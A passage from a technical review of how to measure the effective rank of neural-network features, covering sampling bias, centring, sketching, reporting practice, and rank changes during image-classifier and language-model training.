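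6. Repeat with fewer inputs, for example a half and a quarter of them, using several random draws at each size. If the value is still rising at the full sample size, the sample is too small. Averaging over batches does not help. A hundred batches of 1,000 tokens have the bias of a 1,000-token sample, only with less noise.

### Why small samples give low values

For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived how far a small sample lowers the result. Let $P$ be the number of inputs, $Q$ the number of neurons and $\gamma$ the value for unlimited inputs and neurons. The naive estimate, which simply applies the formula to the sample, satisfies on average

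$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma .$$

When the true value is $\gamma=100$ and there are $Q=512$ neurons, the naive estimate is about 77 with 1,000 inputs and about 46 with 100. A small sample also shrinks the differences between estimates. With 50 inputs and very many neurons, true values of 100 and 200 give estimates of about 33 and 40.

The approximation assumes that $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$ are large and that inputs and neurons are drawn independently at random. It also assumes that all inputs have feature vectors of equal length and that all neurons have equal overall activity. The derivation leaves out centring. Unequal feature-vector lengths make the bias worse, because $1/P$ becomes $1/(P\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the effective fraction of inputs that produce a large response. If half the inputs produce almost no response, $\psi=1/2$ and the estimate from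 100 inputs falls from 46 to about 31.

The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. Write $f_i$ for the feature vector of input $i$, and suppose every $f_i$ has length 1. Then the uncentred participation ratio satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}=\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i,j}(f_i\cdot f_j)^2 ,$$

an average over all pairs of inputs. When $i=j$, the term is always 1. In the example, the average for two different inputs is only about 0.012. With 100 inputs, self-comparisons are 1% of the pairs but contribute 46% of the sum. With a million inputs their contribution would be negligible. Neurons cause the same problem, because each squared dot product is itself a sum over pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself.

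### Correcting the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over products whose indices all differ. They do this separately for the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio, then divide. Each of the two averages is then unbiased. Looping over all the combinations would be slow, so they compute the full sum and subtract the terms with coinciding indices, as in

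$$\sum_{i\ne j}r_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}-\sum_i r_{ii}.$$

The centred version uses products of up to four different inputs, so the expressions are longer and the sample needs at least four inputs. The computing time grows with matrix size as it does for the naive estimate, and the code is public.

A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. To leading order, this remaining bias grows in proportion to $\gamma$, while the bias that the unbiased estimates remove grows with $\gamma^2$. Using these estimates also makes the result vary somewhat more from sample to sample, which is another reason to use several random draws.

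Whether to correct for neurons as well as inputs depends on the question. In the example, $\gamma=100$ describes a hypothetical layer with unlimited neurons of the same kind. The real layer has 512 neurons, and with unlimited inputs its participation ratio would be about 84. Someone studying that layer has observed all its neurons and should correct for inputs only, to estimate the value of 84. Correcting for both estimates the value of 100, which makes sense for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons, or for a random subset of a layer. If only the inputs in the matrix are of interest, as they may be with a complete training set, there is no input sampling bias to correct.

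Chun and colleagues tested the method on simulated activations with a true dimension of 50, generated as dot products of random 50-dimensional vectors plus noise of variance 0.2. They varied the number of inputs with neurons held at 100, then the number of neurons with inputs held at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges, with a slight bias at very small sizes. By the approximation above, the naive estimate would be about 29 for 200 inputs and 100 neurons, and would rise only to 33 with unlimited inputs and the same 100 neurons.

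Their language-model test used Llama 3, with 4,096 neurons per layer and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They measured each language separately, averaged the results and repeated the subsampling 50 times. In the last layer, correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both, while correcting for neurons alone did as badly as no correction. This is because, with a tenth of the sentences (about 48), the $1/P$ term in the formula is about 85 times the $1/Q$ term. At that sample size the naive estimate was far too low, though it preserved the broad pattern across layers. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers that the naive one missed. The true dimension of these features is unknown, so the test shows that the estimate is stable but can't show that it is correct.

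The entropy rank has the same kind of bias, but this correction does not apply to it because entropy is not a ratio of averages of products. For 512 independent neurons with equal variance, where the true entropy rank is 512, random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalue version will be about 396 with 1,000 inputs and 499 with 10,000. On real features with 2,048 dimensions, Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave over 95% of the final value, and they used 25,600. The entropy rank converged more slowly than a thresholded rank. Without a correction, the remedy is to use many more inputs than neurons and check that the value has levelled off.

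### What an uncentred mean does

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose activations are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and we can sample unlimited inputs. All 100 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix equal 1. If we skip centring but still divide by the number of inputs, the matrix gains 100 along the mean direction, so one eigenvalue is 101 and the other 99 are 1.

| Measure | Centred | Uncentred |
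|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank, singular values | 100 | 88 |
| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 100 | 19 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 2.0 |

ReLU activations are never negative, so their means are positive unless a neuron never fires. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, show that this produces one very large eigenvalue along the mean, which can keep the stable rank below a small constant however wide the layer is. For independent ReLU neurons that each receive standard normal input, the stable rank approaches $\pi$, about 3.14, as the layer gets wider. A low uncentred stable rank may therefore reflect the nonlinearity rather than anything the network has learned.

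Leaving activations uncentred also makes comparisons between architectures risky. SwiGLU, a common alternative to ReLU, multiplies two weighted sums after passing one through a smooth nonlinearity. With random Gaussian weights its mean activation is small, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that the uncentred stable rank then grows in proportion to width. So two untrained networks could differ greatly on this measure because their mean activations differ.

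Centring is not always right. The next layer's weights multiply the uncentred activations, so theories about those weights often use the uncentred matrix. Davis and Drusvyatskiy need it to predict when a certain kind of optimiser step will help, and Li and Xu use it in their generalisation bound.

### Sketching very large layers

A flattened layer with 16,384 neurons has a Gram matrix with 268 million entries, which takes about 1 GB in 32-bit numbers. If there are fewer inputs than neurons, one can use the smaller matrix $F^\top F$ instead. Otherwise, one can use a random sketch, which replaces $F$ with $SF$. The matrix $S$ has $r$ rows and one column per neuron, and its entries are independent normal numbers with variance $1/r$. Each of the $r$ new coordinates is a random mixture of all the neurons. The sketch preserves dot products between inputs on average, and the new Gram matrix is only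 $r\times r$.

The rank of $SF$ is at most $r$, so no entropy rank, participation ratio, stable rank or thresholded count computed from the sketch can exceed $r$. Li and Xu set $r$ to an eighth of the layer's dimension for their convolutional networks, up to a maximum of 8,192. The measured effective rank of a layer of 16,384 neurons therefore cannot exceed 2,048, and several of their published values equal such a limit.

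*Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (2025) gives another example, using gradients (the signals that update the weights) instead of features. With a sketch of size 9, the stable rank was 9.0 for a healthy network and 2.9 for one that was training poorly. The sketch distinguished the two networks, but it cannot give a value above 9, so the healthy network's true stable rank could be much higher.

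A sketch lowers the participation ratio even when the ratio is well below the ceiling. Random mixtures behave like sampled neurons in the formula of Chun and colleagues, with $r$ in place of $Q$ and $\gamma$ now standing for the real layer's participation ratio. If that ratio is 100 and there are plenty of inputs, a sketch of size 2,048 gives about 95 and one of size 64 gives about 39. If the estimate is half the sketch size, the true value is roughly the full sketch size. The neuron correction does make sense here, with the sketch coordinates treated as the neurons, even though the sketch used every real neuron.

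Sketches work best when a few directions dominate. Similarly, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that sampling a few columns is enough to approximate the Gram matrix if the stable rank is far below the number of columns. But an approximation that is accurate for the matrix as a whole can still distort the weak directions that affect the entropy rank. Doubling the sketch size is a simple test, since a good estimate should barely change.

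### What to report

To let someone else reproduce an effective rank, a paper should state:

- the model, the training checkpoint and the exact layer, including whether the measurement comes before or after the nonlinearity, normalisation, pooling and any projector;
- the dataset, whether the inputs are training or held-out examples, any augmentation, and how the sample was drawn;
- the number of inputs and neurons, and for text, which tokens and how many separate texts;
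- how convolutional maps became vectors;
- which mean, if any, was subtracted, and any rescaling of the features;
- the formula, whether it uses singular values or eigenvalues, and any cut-off, penalty or division by the number of inputs;
- the numerical precision and the rule for treating small values as zero;
- any bias correction, and whether it covers inputs, neurons or both;
- the type and size of any sketch, with the result for a second size;
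- the values at several sample sizes, their spread over random draws, and whether the final number is an average over batches.

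## Tracking effective rank while a classifier trains

Measuring the same layers at successive points in training shows when a network loses feature directions, and in which layers. Li and Xu did this for image classifiers, using fully connected networks of increasing width and residual networks of increasing depth. Their fully connected results agree well with earlier work. Most of the residual-network numbers reflect the measuring method, although those results look more dramatic.

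### Fully connected networks of increasing width

The fully connected networks classified MNIST's 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each had nine hidden ReLU layers and a linear output layer. The first two hidden layers had 2,048 neurons each, and the other seven all had the same width, between 64 and 4,096. Li and Xu trained the networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128, using SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate, which sets the step size, started at 0.01 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 170. Every network finished with a training error of 0.02% or less.

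Their effective rank is a thresholded rank of the uncentred Gram matrix. In these experiments, a direction counts if its eigenvalue satisfies

$$\lambda_k\;\ge\;\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2L\,\|W\|_F^2\,\prod_i\|W_i\|^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $L$ is the number of layers, $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared weights, and the product runs over the spectral norms of the weight matrices beyond the next layer. Li and Xu set the resolution $\varepsilon$, the size of output difference to ignore, to the value that made their generalisation bound smallest. The cut-off therefore differs between layers, between networks and between stages of training.

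After a short initial transient, the effective ranks fell sharply, sooner and further in larger networks. The table gives the final values for four of the seven widths.

| Layer | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 713 | 710 | 707 | 704 |
| Hidden 1 (always 2,048 neurons) | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Hidden 2 (always 2,048 neurons) | 2,048 | 2,019 | 1,460 | 1,009 |
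| Hidden 3 | 61 | 85 | 79 | 59 |
| Hidden 4 | 23 | 33 | 26 | 22 |
| Hidden 5 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Hidden 6 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Hidden 7 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Hidden 8 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Hidden 9 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 4,970 | 4,969 | 4,390 | 3,908 |

The ReLU can give the first hidden layer a higher rank than the input. By the third hidden layer, the rank is below 100 at every width. Li and Xu print the input dimension as 763, but the images have 784 pixels, and their parameter counts are consistent with 784.

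From the narrowest width to the widest, the seven totals are 4,970, 5,024, 4,994, 4,969, 4,858, 4,390 and 3,908. Li and Xu conclude that extra parameters strengthen compression, reducing effective rank to as little as 1/300 of a layer's dimension. That ratio is a little misleading, because almost all of its change comes from the layer getting wider. The last hidden layer has an effective rank of 13 with 64 neurons and 14 with 4,096. The combined effective rank of the last seven layers falls from 161 to 147. The total falls by 1,062, and 1,039 of that comes from the second hidden layer, whose width never changes.

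Some of that fall may come from a higher cut-off. The count in the input row drops from 713 to 704, even though the images are the same for every network. That drop is small, but the effect may differ in the other layers, which have different cut-offs and spectra. A scale-free measure, such as the participation ratio, would show how much the features of the second hidden layer changed.

### Ceilings and zeros in the residual networks

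A residual network (ResNet) adds the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, so a signal can skip layers. Li and Xu trained ResNets with 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs, with the same optimiser, batch size and weight decay as before. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 50, 150 and 200. Li and Xu also randomly flipped and cropped the training images. In the table of final effective ranks, the percentages are positions along the network. The ceiling is one eighth of the layer's dimension, the size of the random sketch they used to save memory.

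| Position | Dimension | Ceiling | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-74 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 384 | 384 | 384 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 16,384 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 227 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 4,096 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 58 | 0 |
| 100% | 64 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
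| Total, all layers | | | 23,432 | 37,768 | 27,564 | 16,294 | 11,401 | 6,925 |

Of the 30 entries for single layers, 17 equal the ceiling exactly, eight are zero, and five lie in between. An entry at the ceiling gives only a lower limit on the rank. Every layer in ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 is at its ceiling, since the networks' totals, 23,432 and 37,768, exactly equal the sums of their layers' ceilings. ResNet-32's total is higher only because it has more layers.

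The zeros have a different cause. The count for the input falls from at least 384 to 17 and then to 0, even though all six networks received the same CIFAR-10 images, so the cut-off must have changed.

The likely cause is the product of weight norms. These ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's weighted sums to a standard mean and variance. Halving the weights before such a step leaves its output practically unchanged, so weight decay can shrink them with little effect on the loss. But halving one weight matrix at least quadruples the cut-off for the layers well before it, and the effect multiplies over depth. If the spectral norms averaged 0.8, the product would raise the input's cut-off about 4,800-fold in ResNet-20 and about $10^{21}$-fold in ResNet-110. Li and Xu treat each ResNet as a plain chain of layers in this calculation, although signals in the real network can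 bypass most of the matrices in the product.

A layer with an effective rank of zero can therefore still carry information. ResNet-110 misclassified about 5.8% of test images, the lowest rate of the six, even though all the information it used to classify them had passed through such layers.

The count that enters Li and Xu's bound falls as ResNets get deeper, with ResNet-110 having zeros where ResNet-20 has at least 384. The section on bounds covers whether that makes the bound a good guide to the generalisation gap. The drop is weak evidence that deeper ResNets use fewer feature directions. The curves over training time are also weak evidence of how many directions a network uses, because the weight norms and $\varepsilon$ change during training and a ceiling hides any change above it. The fully connected results are more reliable, because Li and Xu computed those Gram matrices in full,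 and the dozen or so directions in the late layers match what other researchers found with different cut-offs.

### Earlier depth profiles

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used the TwoNN estimator to measure how dimension changes with depth in 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and averaged the results. In ResNets and in VGG networks, which are plain convolutional chains, the intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20% to 40% of the depth, then fell steadily. For a larger sample from all categories, the dimension was between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 neurons. The method tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the true peak may be higher. *Dimensionality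 compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same rise and fall for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and another network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

The rise is puzzling, because a smooth layer cannot add dimensions to a surface. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of several layers is the product of the layers' individual Jacobians, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor. The rank of the Jacobian therefore cannot rise with depth, and neither can the true dimension of the surface on which the features lie.

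So the estimated rise probably comes from what the estimator can detect. An earlier experiment by Ansuini and colleagues supports this. They added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for every pixel in the image, which stretched the cloud of images along one line. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3, although the images now varied in an extra way. A network trained on these images reached about 98% accuracy, and its estimated dimension rose and then fell with depth. The same network trained on ordinary MNIST showed no early rise. They interpret this to mean that the early layers remove irrelevant brightness differences, after which the other directions become visible in the distances between neighbours. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar warning about stretched data. In its synthetic task, the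 estimated intrinsic dimension fell with depth from the start.

The rank of the feature matrix can still rise, as it did in the first hidden layer of Li and Xu's MNIST networks, because the rank can exceed the intrinsic dimension.

Feng and colleagues also measured the rank of the Jacobian in trained ImageNet networks. Computing the full Jacobian for part of ResNet-50 required over 150 GB of memory and several days for a single input, so they took derivatives with respect to only a small patch of the image. The ranks measured this way fell with depth in ResNets, in transformers (which mix information between image patches through attention) and in MLP-Mixers (which do so with fully connected layers). They then counted how many principal components of the final features are needed to preserve 95% of the network's classification performance. The count was 131 of 2,048 for ResNet-50, 149 of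 512 for ResNet-18 and 344 of 768 for the transformer Swin-T.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, compared the rank of each layer's features with how useful those features are. They fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to the features of each layer, and measured rank by counting the covariance eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest one. Because this cut-off is relative, the count does not depend on the features' overall scale.

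In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh of 19 layers reached 95% of the final accuracy. In the layers after that, which Masarczyk and colleagues call the tunnel, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. The tunnel's trained weights still matter, since resetting them to their initial values greatly reduced accuracy. Within the first 75 training steps of VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers dropped close to the number of classes, where it stayed until the end of training.

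ResNets follow this pattern less closely. In ResNet-34, the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy only at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100. The rank was higher than in VGG-19, and it spiked at layer 29. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) found that the effective dimension in ResNet-56 tends to grow towards the later stages. *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence* (2022) summarises those results and adds that the dimension drops only at the very end, where the network has to sort the images into ten classes. It also reports that harder datasets produced higher dimensions, with MNIST lowest and CIFAR-10 highest.

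The tunnel can hurt performance on other tasks. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the probes usually performed best on the last layer before the tunnel. The harm varies with the architecture, the training data, the image resolution and the augmentation.

### Neural collapse and the number nine

A late-layer rank close to the number of classes has a geometric explanation. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers that continue training after they stop making errors on the training set. In the last hidden layer, the features of each class gather at their class mean. The class means become equally long and equally far apart once the overall mean is subtracted.

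This predicts an exact effective rank. Suppose there are $C$ classes of equal size, and let $m_i$ be the mean of class $i$ minus the overall mean. Under neural collapse,

$$m_i\cdot m_j=a\Big(\delta_{ij}-\frac1C\Big),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $a$ sets the scale. Consider the matrix of these dot products. It sends the vector of all ones to zero, because the entries in each row add up to $a(1-C/C)=0$. It multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by $a$, because the $1/C$ terms cancel. Such vectors form a space of $C-1$ dimensions. The matrix therefore has $C-1$ eigenvalues equal to $a$ and one equal to zero. The covariance matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues divided by $C$.

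Two class means lie on a line, three form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and four form a tetrahedron. Ten class means spread equally over nine directions, so the entropy rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal 9. If the features are not centred, the overall mean can add a tenth direction. These counts are close to the 12 to 14 directions in the last layers of Li and Xu's fully connected networks. Their ResNet measurements cannot test the prediction because the sketch of the final layer had size 8, too small to show nine directions.

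Real networks collapse only approximately, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose 95% of the variance in a layer of 512 neurons lies in nine equal directions and the other 5% is spread evenly over the remaining 503. The stable rank is 9.5, the participation ratio 10.0, the entropy rank on eigenvalues 13.4 and the entropy rank on singular values 221. Counting eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest gives 9. If the leftover variance rises from 5% to 6%, that count jumps to 512, because all the weak eigenvalues cross the cut-off together.

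The geometry also needs enough neurons. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 999 directions, but the last feature layer of ResNet-18 has only 512 neurons.

Neural collapse on the training images does not carry over fully to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images. They also report several settings where stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. A count of nine on training images is therefore weak evidence about the count on test images.

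### Is feature learning responsible?

Feature rank can fall with depth even in an untrained network, because multiplying many random matrices makes one direction dominate, so the fall alone does not prove that training caused it. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* describes how quickly rank collapses with depth in untrained networks without normalisation. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance in each layer of VGG-16, and the profile across layers looked much the same before and after training. The intrinsic dimension, by contrast, was nearly flat across the untrained network, and training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, however, the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose.

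A better test compares lazy training with feature learning. This can be circular, because *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) and other recent work use low-dimensional representations as a sign of the feature-learning regime. The comparison is informative only if the experimenter sets the regime in another way, such as through the scale of the initial weights or of the output.

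In *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) controlled how lazy training was by dividing the target values by a factor $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ makes training lazier because it works like scaling up the output. They trained four-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and scored the last hidden layer from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the features occupy only the directions needed to express the network's output.

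| $\alpha$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 92.7% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 100% | 92.4% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 100% | 88.3% | 0.56 |

The lazier networks used more features, and their eigenvalues decayed more slowly. All three networks fitted the training data perfectly, so a low rank is not necessary for fitting it. In the toy task of *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, the size of the initial weights determined whether a network was lazy or learned features. The feature-learning network was lower-dimensional and correctly classified a region left out of training, which the lazy network failed to do. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) analyses a theoretical model whose spectrum follows a power law. The exponent barely changes in the lazy regime, while strong feature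 learning can divide the spectrum into four regions.

Architecture can also determine the regime. When Nam and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the score was 0.66 without batch normalisation and 0.07 with it. The batch-normalised network used only about 100 features, one per class.

Compression can come late in training as well as early. Nam and colleagues followed a small transformer that learned modular division. It showed grokking, meaning it fitted the training examples long before it did well on new ones. Its features still looked lazy at step 200, before test accuracy rose, but had concentrated in a few directions by step 3,000, after accuracy had risen. Compression in VGG-19 took only 75 steps.

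Feature learning can lower the rank without improving the features. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues encoded each MNIST image's label in its first ten pixels. The code was correct in training but random at test time. A fully trained network concentrated on ten features, relied on the code and generalised poorly. A network with only its last layer trained kept using many features, relied on the whole image and generalised better.

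### Random labels

Training on random labels tests whether compression depends on having something general to learn, and the results seem to conflict. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network to fit shuffled MNIST labels perfectly. Its intrinsic dimension rose considerably in the second half of the network, whereas with the true labels it fell. Nam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with none, a tenth or all of the labels shuffled. All three networks concentrated on ten features, with scores below 0.1, and only the test accuracy differed.

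These results may be compatible, because the two measures depend on different distances. When features gather in ten tight clusters, the distances between clusters dominate the covariance matrix, and the linear rank is close to nine. But a point's nearest neighbours are usually in its own cluster. TwoNN uses only the ratio of neighbour distances, so it can give a high dimension for the scatter within a cluster, however tight the cluster is. The networks, datasets and training procedures also differed, and measuring both quantities on the same network would show whether the results are compatible. The ResNet-18 result does show that a classifier can compress its features to about one direction per class, by linear measures, while only memorising.

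### The neural tangent kernel as data and width grow

Effective rank can also describe how a network is able to change. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters:

$$\Theta_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

If a small gradient step changes the output on input $i$, the kernel entry $\Theta_{ij}$ determines how much the output on input $j$ changes. The effective rank of $\Theta$ is therefore roughly the number of independent ways the network's outputs can change. It is a different quantity from the effective rank of a feature matrix. The kernel stays fixed in fully lazy training, so a change in its effective rank is a sign that training is not fully lazy.

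In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy rank of this kernel on test data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks with Adam and averaged the results over 20 runs. The effective rank decreased during much of training. They then compared networks at their lowest test loss, varying either the width with a small fixed dataset or the amount of data with a small fixed network.

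Test loss fell at about the same rate with greater width as with more data, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of whichever was increased. The effective rank, however, rose with width and fell with more data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a small network given more data has to discard the less useful directions, whereas a wider one can keep more of them. The rise with width levelled off at about 500 neurons per layer for the two MNIST-style datasets and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In most cases, the relative change in the kernel during training began to shrink at about the same width, which is a sign of lazier training.

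Li and Xu found the opposite trend with width, but they measured features instead of the kernel, used a scale-dependent rank and trained with a different optimiser. In Nikolaou and colleagues' experiments, the same measure moved in opposite directions when the amount of data changed and when the width changed, although test loss improved in both cases. A lower effective rank is therefore not a reliable sign of a better network when the amount of data or the width changes.

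## Tracking effective rank in language models

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. This is a classification task, like sorting CIFAR-10 images, but the classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of them, while a layer often has only a few thousand neurons. The evenly spaced class means of neural collapse cannot fit into so few dimensions, so that theory gives no simple target for the effective rank. In practice, the rank falls, rises and then falls again during training.

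### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They used released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, from models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and recorded the last layer's activations at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. They computed the entropy rank from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance (the version of RankMe that gives lower values) and fitted a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, to the spectrum. A larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance.

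The training loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank changed direction twice. The rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up. An OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from step 1,000 produced repetitive text that ignored its context. The rank then grew two- to threefold before shrinking again as variance concentrated along the leading eigenvectors. Li and colleagues call the last two phases "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking", although the training loss contains no term for either.

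The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers, and it did not depend on the number of texts, their length or the dataset. There may be more than three phases, though, since the 7B OLMo-2 model showed signs of another expansion and compression late in its training run of about 4 trillion tokens.

### What the models learn in each phase

To find out what the expansion is for, Li and colleagues compared Pythia models with a simple counting model. The counting model finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 72% of these endings were at most four tokens long, so the counting model mostly captures short-range statistics. The rank correlation between its probabilities and Pythia's rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, then levelled off or fell slightly.

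Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions, rose through both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy jumped at about the time the correlation stopped rising, and most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short patterns during expansion and long-range dependencies during compression.

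The conclusion about short patterns has better support. Trivia questions are short, and answering them without reference material requires stored facts, so the late jump may come partly from learning rarer facts.

The link to rank is also only a correlation over the course of training. Across checkpoints of the same model, SciQ accuracy and effective rank had correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. Many quantities correlate because they drift in one direction during training, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent observations, which makes the very small published p-values hard to interpret. Since SciQ accuracy also improved while the rank was rising, the sign of the correlation depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". Holding the rank up artificially while training continued would be a stronger test.

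### Removing the directions with the most variance

In another experiment, Li and colleagues measured SciQ accuracy after removing the leading eigenvectors from the representation, and again after keeping only those eigenvectors. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
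| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top ten directions changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, while keeping only those ten reduced it to chance or below. The directions with the most variance therefore don't necessarily hold the information a task requires. The choice between answers depends on the differences between their scores, so a direction that raises or lowers all four scores together can have a very large variance without affecting the choice.

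Removing ten directions from a layer with a couple of thousand neurons leaves almost all the directions in place, so it is a milder intervention than keeping only ten. Keeping ten random directions would probably ruin accuracy too, so the test does not show that the leading directions are less useful than others. The test covers only one task, but it does rule out a common reading of effective rank, in which a value of 100 means that 100 directions are enough to run the model and a falling value means that the weak directions have lost their content.

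### A toy model with frequent and rare tokens

Li and colleagues propose an explanation for why the rank rises and then falls, based on a linear model. As in real language modelling, some tokens are much more frequent than others, and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are tokens.

Let $F$ contain the features, with one column per example, and let $W$ contain the output weights, so that $WF$ gives each token's score. Let $A$ be the matrix of prediction errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct token and minus 0 for the others. If the inputs are orthonormal, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) in very small steps gives

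$$\dot F=-W^\top A,\qquad \dot W=-AF^\top,$$

where the dots mean rates of change and the learning rate is 1. These equations imply that $FF^\top-W^\top W$ stays constant. If it starts at zero, $F$ and $W$ always have the same nonzero singular values, and each of them changes at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i=-\sigma_i\,\big(q_i^\top A\,v_i\big),$$

where $v_i$ and $q_i$ are unit vectors that describe the direction's pattern over examples and over tokens.

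Frequent tokens account for more of the columns of $A$, so the directions that separate them grow first. Each direction also grows in proportion to its current size. This alone cannot lower the effective rank, because doubling every singular value leaves their proportions unchanged. The effective rank falls only if the remaining errors align best with directions that are already large.

In the simulation, the frequent classes separated first, and then the features spread out as predictions for those classes became more confident. The rare classes separated last. With no unused dimensions left, the model reused existing ones, and after about 200 steps the largest singular value grew faster than the second largest.

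Compression disappeared when all classes were equally frequent, and also when four classes had three dimensions, which is enough to space them evenly. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the rank rose and then levelled off. Compression in the toy model therefore depends on the class frequencies, the number of dimensions and the loss, but a real transformer is not linear and its inputs overlap, so other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

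Independent evidence indicates that real models learn token frequencies early. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports regressions that predict a model's token probabilities from simple statistics, including how common each token is. The influence of token frequency rose sharply at first, then fell sharply. When it peaked, the regressions explained 86% to 98% of the variance. This pattern fits the first part of the toy model's explanation, but it does not test the claim that rare tokens cause compression.

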